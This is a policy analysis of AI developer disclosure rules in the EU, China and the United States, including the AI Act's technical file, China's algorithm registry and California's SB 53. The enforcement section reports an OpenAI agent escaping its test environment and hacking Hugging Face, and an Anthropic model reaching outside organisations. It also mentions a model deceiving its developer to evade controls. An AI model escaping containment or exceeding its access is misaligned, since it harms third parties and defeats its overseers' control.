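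Rules on algorithms would also involve far fewer countries. Any government can order companies to keep its residents' data at home, but only a government with an advanced developer on its territory has design secrets to protect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. It classes France and Canada as borderline because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models but, on outside estimates, use less than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that define a frontier model in California law. Sharing bans are therefore unlikely to spread to dozens of countries as data localisation did. Bans in the United States and China alone would still cover most of the models that worry safety regulators.

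The United States and China are also the two governments least inclined to compromise. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that American federal policy has moved closer to China's state-led approach, mainly to win the race with China, while countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore favour harmonisation. The countries that most want common rules have the fewest secrets to contribute. Because there are few developers, governments can also work informally. An official who wants three or four companies to stay silent may only have to ask them, and a search of statutes would not turn up the request.

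Privacy rights caused much of the disruption to data flows between allies, but they matter less for algorithms. Schrems could object to transfers of his own data, but nobody has a comparable personal right in the number of layers in a neural network. That detail may be the developer's trade secret, but the developer can choose to reveal it to a regulator. Training data is a partial exception because it often contains personal information. Otherwise, a court is unlikely to block sharing that both governments want. Barriers to sharing knowledge about algorithms would mostly have to be deliberate, so they depend more on the rivalry in Huq's argument than data rules did.

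Some developers publish their models' weights. Once they do, no government can withhold the weights, and a regulator anywhere can download the model and test it. But the weights do not show the developer's objectives, its training material or what went wrong in its own tests, and a ban on sharing could still cover all of these.

Algorithms may face tighter rules than data because their disclosure is harder to reverse. A regulator can order a company to delete personal records or stop sending new ones, which deprives the recipient of most of what it wanted. But no order can make a rival's engineers forget a training method they have read about, and a single document may save them years of trials. Stopping the exchange afterwards, which deterred the two governments from cheating in the repeated game, does not undo this loss. A cautious government may therefore refuse even the first exchange.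 However, AI methods go out of date quickly. If a secret loses most of its value in a year, a government could delay disclosure for a year instead of banning it permanently.

### The case for convergence on European rules

Some observers expect AI rules to converge on Europe's instead of fragmenting. Under the "Brussels effect", EU regulation tends to become a worldwide standard because companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product. Many companies did this with the GDPR.

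*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that the AI Act could have the same influence. A company must comply to sell in the EU's single market, the law can reach a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, and the most serious violations can bring fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The article cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, and American companies were the largest group among these. This shows that foreign companies pay attention to the law, but they must do so to sell in Europe, so it does not show that they apply its rules in other markets.

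Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) contrasts it with the GDPR, which many countries imitated, and names Peru as an exception, though Peru may lack the supervisors to enforce its laws. In a count running to July 2026, Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

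The EU has also become less certain of its own rules. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that a regulation in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to CEPA, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told European officials that a proposed pause did not go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to digital rules.

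Even a strong Brussels effect might do little to increase disclosure outside the EU. Companies applied the GDPR widely because they had rebuilt their data systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and, at little extra cost, give European officials a full technical file and other governments a short one. They also report the counter-argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs the code would find it expensive to make a less safe version for other markets.

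The two arguments are compatible. Europe may change how developers build models for everyone while remaining the only place where officials receive the full file. People in other countries would then benefit from European safety measures that their own regulators could not check.

European influence can also take a looser form. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the AI Act sets procedures more than fixed answers, and that its influence abroad is likely to come from regulators experimenting and learning from one another. ECDPM's *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* likewise recommends that the EU pursue partnership, noting that India, Brazil and Japan are developing their own digital rules. This kind of convergence would depend on regulators being able to compare findings, so a sharing ban would damage it more than it would damage the Brussels effect, which needs only companies that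 want to sell in Europe.

### Huq's later view

Huq (2025) returned to the subject in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a review of three books. In one of them, *Digital Empires*, Anu Bradford, the legal scholar known for her work on the Brussels effect, predicted that democracies would move towards the European approach. Huq accepted that European laws influence others, citing Colorado's AI law, but doubted that this influence mattered much. Companies can now identify where their users are and offer each country a different version of their products. China's market is so large that a "Beijing effect" might be just as likely. A small country that had to choose between European privacy rules and Chinese subsidies might well choose the subsidies.

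Huq nevertheless saw reasons for some convergence. He regarded conflict over digital regulation as secondary to struggles over energy, raw materials and military power, and governments can agree more easily when less is at stake. Citizens in different countries also have similar worries about technology, and a government that wants to ease those worries can save effort by borrowing another's law, as China did with parts of the GDPR. But Huq expected rivalry between the United States and China to limit agreement to less important questions.

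This is compatible with Huq's 2024 forecast. Governments could converge on labels for AI-generated images, say, while keeping the training methods of their best models secret from each other. But his case for convergence assumes that digital matters are secondary, and he wrote that "a great power can operate, perhaps, without generative AI". The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest that the American government no longer thinks so, at least about the most capable models. If frontier AI now belongs in the same category as energy and weapons, Huq's reason for expecting agreement does not apply to it, and his earlier prediction of secrecy becomes more plausible.

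The Council on Foreign Relations article that calls fragmentation the new normal predicts that the important decisions about AI will come from the places that use it, such as banks that assess borrowers, laboratories that develop diagnostic tests and city governments that set investment priorities. Separate national rules suit such uses fairly well. A French banking supervisor can judge a lender's scoring system under French law without knowing what Japan's supervisor thinks of another lender's system. General-purpose models are different, because a dangerous ability acquired in training is present in every product built on the model, in every country. French and Japanese officials who examine the same model therefore need many of the same facts about it, even though their laws differ.

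## What the European Union makes developers reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record how they built an AI system and why they built it that way, and lets officials demand the record. Its disclosure duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Separate duties will apply later to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending.

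### The file on a general-purpose model

The amended text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand this over if a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks for it.
2. Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
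3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical file. According to the copy on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, the file must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and information about the data. It must also include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Huq expected governments to seek almost exactly this information, but the annex also requires the reasons for the design choices. A competitor might value those reasons even more than the settings, because they could show which alternatives had failed.

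The text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 already contained this wording, so Huq was describing a demand that Europe was about to make. Whether officials use it is the harder test of his forecast.

Annex XI doesn't make clear how much a developer must say about its objective. It requires "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". For the video recommender described earlier, the AI Office could take this to include *w*, the weight on watch time, while a developer could argue that it need only say that watch time and satisfaction both count. The Commission can amend the annex as technology changes, but for now the detail required depends on what the AI Office will accept.

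Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* says that developers must test these models using state-of-the-art methods, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that they must notify the Commission that they have such a model.

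Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under an open-source licence do not have to keep the technical file or inform business customers. They lose this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

Officials, business customers and the public are entitled to very different amounts of information:

| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
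|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | On request | Yes | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | On request | Yes | No duty |
| Training data | Detailed account on request | Type, origin and selection | Summary |
| Test results | On request | Enough to understand abilities and limits | No duty |
| Objective, design choices and reasons | On request | No duty | No duty |
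| Serious incidents (systemic risk only) | Without waiting for a request | No duty | No duty |
| Source code | During an evaluation | No duty | No duty |

A company that builds a medical assistant on the model can learn how many parameters the model has, but has no right to know which behaviors the developer rewarded in training. A regulator in a country without its own disclosure law has only what the public has, which is the training summary and whatever else the developer chooses to publish.

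### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets out what developers must achieve and leaves much of the method to a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another way that they comply. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026).

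The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the technical file. The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. The safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, changes more. Its signatories agree to send the AI Office, without being asked, a description of their safety procedures and then a report on each model by the time they release it. In the report, the developer explains how it trained and tested the model and how it intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority when they clash. The choice of intended behaviour is a design decision in Huq's sense.

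### How far the AI Office can go

Suppose Tallow, an invented Canadian company with a worldwide turnover of €200 million, trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells a chatbot based on it in the EU. Tallow has not signed the code. It appoints a representative in the EU, as foreign developers must, notifies the Commission and starts its file.

The architecture entry gives the number of layers and parameters. Under objectives, Tallow explains that it first trained the model to predict text and then adjusted it to maximise a score. Users' ratings of its answers made up 80 per cent of the score, and whether the user came back the next day made up the other 20. Under "rationale and assumptions", Tallow writes that it assumed returning users were satisfied. People also come back to a chatbot that flatters them, so an official who reads this will see a problem that no amount of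 chatting with the product would have made obvious.

The AI Office could then go through these stages:

1. **An informal question.** Tallow can answer voluntarily, and many enquiries may end here.
2. **A formal request under Article 91.** The Office can ask for the file and for anything else it needs to judge compliance, such as the experiments that led Tallow to settle on 20 per cent. A developer that ignores the request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can face a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. In practice, the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one before imposing a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
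3. **An evaluation under Article 92.** If Tallow's answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* says it can request access through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model, or through other technical means, including source code.
4. **Orders and fines.** The Commission can require Tallow to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to withdraw the model from the market.

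Article 92 also allows the AI Office to carry out an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, even if stage 2 has not failed. It can do so in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft rules for these evaluations covered model weights and their hosting infrastructure as well as source code. The recitals of the final regulation, on EUR-Lex, repeat the Act's broader wording about "appropriate technical means". Under either version, an evaluation can reveal much more about a model than the technical file does.

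The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Three per cent of Tallow's turnover is only €6 million, so its ceiling is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The 7 per cent ceiling mentioned in some press reports is for prohibited uses of AI.

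None of these articles stops Tallow from giving the same file to the Canadian government. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive the file, not the developer, which can show it to anyone. So only the first half of Huq's forecast has come true in the EU.

The AI Office has few staff for the powers it holds. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that the office should be able to evaluate dangerous cyber abilities itself instead of relying on developers' statements, and notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It also points out that the Act is hard to enforce against a developer outside European jurisdiction. Italy banned the app of the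 Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours in 2025, but anyone could still download the weights.

### High-risk systems

Developers of high-risk systems must prepare the technical file before the product goes on sale. Annex IV, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, again requires them to describe key design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. They must also describe the people they expect the system to be used on and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to explain what the program counts as a good candidate and what accuracy was given up to treat groups of applicants more evenly.

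National authorities will enforce most of these rules. Article 74 gives them full access to the developer's documentation and its training and testing data where they need it. They can see the source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if checks based on the documents and data have proved insufficient. As with general-purpose models, officials must try explanations and tests before they ask for source code.

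None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

A video recommender would usually fall outside both sets of rules, because it is neither a general-purpose model nor on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets the Commission require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders. European officials can therefore demand the fact in Huq's example.

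### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

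Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has publicly described the requests without naming the recipients. She told Euractiv in August that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said the Commission did not write to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some. In October she confirmed in a Reuters interview, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), that Chinese companies had also received requests.

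Another set of letters concerned copyright. Euractiv had found that many developers published summaries of their training data with little detail, or none, a year after the duty to publish began. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to those that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while Reuters gives that number for the safety questions.

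The subjects Virkkunen has described do not include a model's objective. The letters are not public and may go further, but on the available evidence the AI Office first used its powers to ask about safety practices and training data, not about the design decisions that Huq thought governments would want most.

The press has reported more about two companies than the Commission has said. In July, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, also during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and that the AI Office had sent them requests after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient.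 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report.

That judgement rests on Euronews's reporting alone. Constantin (2026) points out in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech in Dublin the same day. If the report is right, compelled disclosure was needed because voluntary disclosure had failed, but Euronews does not explain what was missing.

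Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). At the start of December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or any finding that either had broken the law.

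### Do the duties begin before release?

Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act may not cover. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

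Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come to the law's attention"), finds a structural gap in the Act because the duties to document, evaluate and report all depend on a developer putting the model on the market. A developer may run a dangerous model internally without intending to release it.

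The Commission reads the law more broadly. Virkkunen told Reuters that it covers a model's entire life cycle. An unnamed official was more cautious, telling Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase". The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

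The Act's text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if nothing before release mattered. But the duty applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, so Scannell's side can reply that a model still in testing does not yet meet that definition. The official's approach also has a practical weakness, because it gives the AI Office authority only once the harm has spread. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

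The answer will determine how early European officials can learn about the most capable models, which developers often use internally before selling them. On Scannell's reading, the AI Office is entitled to a file once the model is on the market, but to nothing before then. So a developer could refuse to answer the office's questions about an unreleased model even if no foreign law prevented it from answering.

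## What China and the United States make developers reveal

Chinese officials can test a chatbot before its developer opens it to the public. American federal officials can do so only if the developer agrees, and the AI Office's powers at that stage are in doubt. Since Huq's article appeared, China has kept its disclosure duties and applied them to hundreds more services, while the US government has dropped the federal duty that Huq cited. California now has its own disclosure duty, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

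### China's algorithm registry

China began with recommendation algorithms. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022), in force since March 2022, cover services that use algorithms to choose, rank or generate what people see online, and apps that assign work to delivery riders.

A provider must file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which broadly means it can influence what many people think or do. Within 10 working days of launch, the provider must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, what type of algorithm it uses and for what purpose. It must also send a self-assessment of the algorithm's security and the text it proposes to publish. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the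 provider must display on its website or app.

Officials can carry out their own security assessments, and the provider has to give them technical help and data. Everyone who takes part in an assessment, except the provider, must keep confidential any commercial secrets and personal information they learn. A provider that fails to file can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large platform, but officials can also suspend updates to its content, which would be far more serious for a video app.

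The rules require providers to publish the "basic principles, purposes and motives" of their recommendations. This covers Huq's own example of a design decision, the metric that a system optimises, but the published entries give little away. The CAC released the first 30 in August 2022, most of them a single page long. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, describe the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network. It amounts to this formula:

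score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction coefficient

An outsider could have guessed most of that, as Sheehan and Du point out. The entry leaves out the value of the coefficient and how Weibo measures each kind of popularity. The entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, is similarly vague. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* translates it. The app uses past clicks, viewing time, likes and shares to predict how likely a user is to interact with a video, and it adds some unfamiliar and random videos for variety. In terms of the video recommender described earlier, the public learns that watch time matters but doesn't learn the value of *w*.

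The CAC receives more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du studied the registry's user manual and found that companies must upload a security self-assessment, which the public cannot see. Companies must also state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information and, according to Sheehan and Du, name every dataset they trained it on. But Pekingnology, which read the same manual, describes the dataset fields as optional, and says the description of the algorithm is limited to 200 characters. Neither could see the pages on "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention, where a company might have to explain its objective in more detail.

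Sheehan and Du conclude that Chinese technology companies were not handing over their code, despite some news reports in 2022 suggesting they might be. They also doubt that the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received, citing a report that ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to explain its algorithms to officials in metaphors and simplified language. But they see the registry as a start, because officials can use it to see where they lack information and what to ask for next.

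### Filing a chatbot

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover chatbots and image generators. An April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China for a security assessment before offering its service to the public. The final version requires this only for services that can sway public opinion, according to the Library of Congress (2023). It also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a developer that uses its model only internally.

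On paper, these services go through the same filing procedure as recommendation algorithms. In practice most chatbots face a much harder one, as the pseudonymous Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It worked roughly like this:

1. The company completed the ordinary algorithm filing, which was largely a formality.
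2. If the service was open to the public, the company prepared another filing. This contained a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company created test accounts so that the provincial regulator could try the model before release. Some lawyers said the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing.
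4. If the results were unsatisfactory, the company adjusted the model and the officials tested it again.
5. Once the officials were satisfied, the CAC accepted the filing and the service could go online.

Bit Wise notes that two leading scholars disagreed about what to call this process. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies merely had to register, while Matt Sheehan thought the process worked more like licensing because officials withheld acceptance until satisfied with a model's safety. The repeated tests support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. However, the lawyers described a procedure that changed constantly and differed from company to company.

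Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the officials' main concern was political and other prohibited content. A foreign safety regulator could learn very little from a list of blocked keywords about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But Chinese officials could use the test accounts to check for that too.

Once a service is online, officials can demand explanations under Article 19 of the measures. The law firm CMS translates the subjects they can ask about as the "source, scale, type, labelling rules, algorithm mechanism" and other matters concerning the training data. "Algorithm mechanism" is the closest of these to design decisions. Unlike the EU's Annex XI, Article 19 does not list the reasons for a developer's choices, although an official could presumably ask for them under "other matters". The officials, not the company, are again bound to confidentiality.

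A Chinese national standard gives companies more detailed instructions, such as getting permission before using personal information or copyrighted material as training data. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, comes with a warning that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

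### Filings so far

The number of filings has grown quickly. Developers had successfully filed 190 models by August 2024, according to Bit Wise. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 services by 31 October. Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they run on a model that someone else has already filed.

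These figures count only services whose filings succeeded, and one company can file several. The CAC does not publish failures, and a company that fails testing can adjust its model and try again. The totals therefore show how widely the duty applies, but not how much officials learn from each filing or how many models they have kept off the market.

Apple Intelligence was on the Chinese regulator's July 2026 list of newly filed services for mobile phones, according to Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). An American company's service can therefore complete China's filing procedure. The filing may reveal little about the most advanced American models, because AI that runs on a phone is usually much smaller.

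### The American federal duty and its repeal

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Besides the general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the order set a lower one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. Such models might help someone design a pathogen. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026).

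The federal government tests models only when developers agree to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examines models before release for their potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. The Biden administration set up this testing, and it has continued after the change of president.

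### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
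- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months; and
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

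Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The summaries on internal use give California officials information that the AI Office may have no right to demand, because they cover models not yet on sale. But the state receives only a summary of the developer's own conclusions, and the law gives it no power to test the model.

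SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The other main case is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A hack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not fit either case, though it was serious enough to prompt questions from Brussels.

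New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

Neither law requires developers to disclose what they trained their models to optimise. California's AB 2013, a separate law in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, but not of their training objectives. American lawmakers have so far been more interested in dangerous capabilities than in the design decisions that Huq expected governments to ask about.

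### Voluntary access under the June 2026 order

Federal officials became more interested in early access after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and the model's cyberattack abilities alarmed the government. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can:

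1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is likely to be covered;
2. give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners"; and
3. work with officials to choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give partners access on 31 March, officials could start testing on 1 March, and customers might have to wait until May.

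The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this cooperation with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". The scheme is therefore not compelled disclosure, although a developer that wants government contracts or fears later restrictions may not feel entirely free to refuse.

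Officials who receive access must observe suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The order does not prevent a developer from giving the same model to a foreign regulator, and "trusted partners" could in principle include a foreign AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. But the order leaves the terms to the scheme. The administration reportedly completed the scheme in early August and declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026), so outsiders do not know whether it limits what participants may tell other governments.

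### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Trump has been trying to use this power against state AI laws since December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

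None of these measures is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. The courts had not settled the question by the end of November.

Pressure has still had an effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, dropped important safety and testing requirements.

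A bill in Congress could have a greater effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on an early version of the FRONTIER Act by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. In November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that are more protective than the federal law.

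Her version has better prospects now that Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible. A standard that set a minimum for the states would restore compelled disclosure nationally, while one that barred stricter state rules without imposing strong federal duties would remove most of what California has added since Huq's forecast.

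### Three governments compared

The table compares what developers of general-purpose models must disclose. It includes Chinese rules on recommender systems where they add a requirement. "Officials only" means the public has no right to the information.

| Information | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Compulsory on request; officials only | Officials can ask about algorithm mechanisms; recommenders must publish an outline | No duty |
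| Training data | Compulsory; details to officials on request, summary to the public | Compulsory on request; officials only | California: compulsory public summary |
| Test results | Compulsory on request; officials only | Compulsory self-assessment with the filing; officials only | California: compulsory public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments; findings on internal use to officials only |
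| Incidents | Compulsory for models with systemic risk; officials only | Compulsory reports of illegal content; officials only | California: compulsory for critical safety incidents; officials only |
| Source code | AI Office can request access during an evaluation | No express duty, but officials can demand technical support | No duty |
| Weights | AI Office may seek access during an evaluation | No express duty; officials use test accounts | No duty; voluntary access to the model before release |

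Every duty in the American column comes from a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier, the column would have shown only the federal reporting duty, which was about to end. The EU asks for the most information, including the reasons for design choices, while California makes more of the safety information public. China is the only one of the three where officials routinely test a chatbot before its public release.

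The incidents row groups different kinds of events under one label. Under Article 14 of its 2023 measures, China requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Such content could include political speech that would be legal in California. A model that evaded its developer's controls without producing anything illegal might count as an incident in California without triggering Article 14.

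### Counting transparency requirements

Digital Policy Alert attempted a broader comparison in 2024. Its researchers took five AI principles from the OECD, divided them into 74 possible regulatory requirements and searched 11 rulebooks for each. The rulebooks came from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, report what share of each jurisdiction's requirements concerned transparency:

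| Jurisdictions | Share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea | 25% |
| China and the EU | 15% |
| United States | Under 10% |

These percentages measure the share of requirements that concern transparency, not the amount of information demanded. A law with six transparency requirements out of 40 would score 15 per cent, while one with only three out of 12 would score 25 per cent. The four highest-scoring jurisdictions had only proposed their laws at the time. South Korea's law has been in force since January 2026, while Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. The three American documents included a voluntary risk framework and the Biden order, since revoked.

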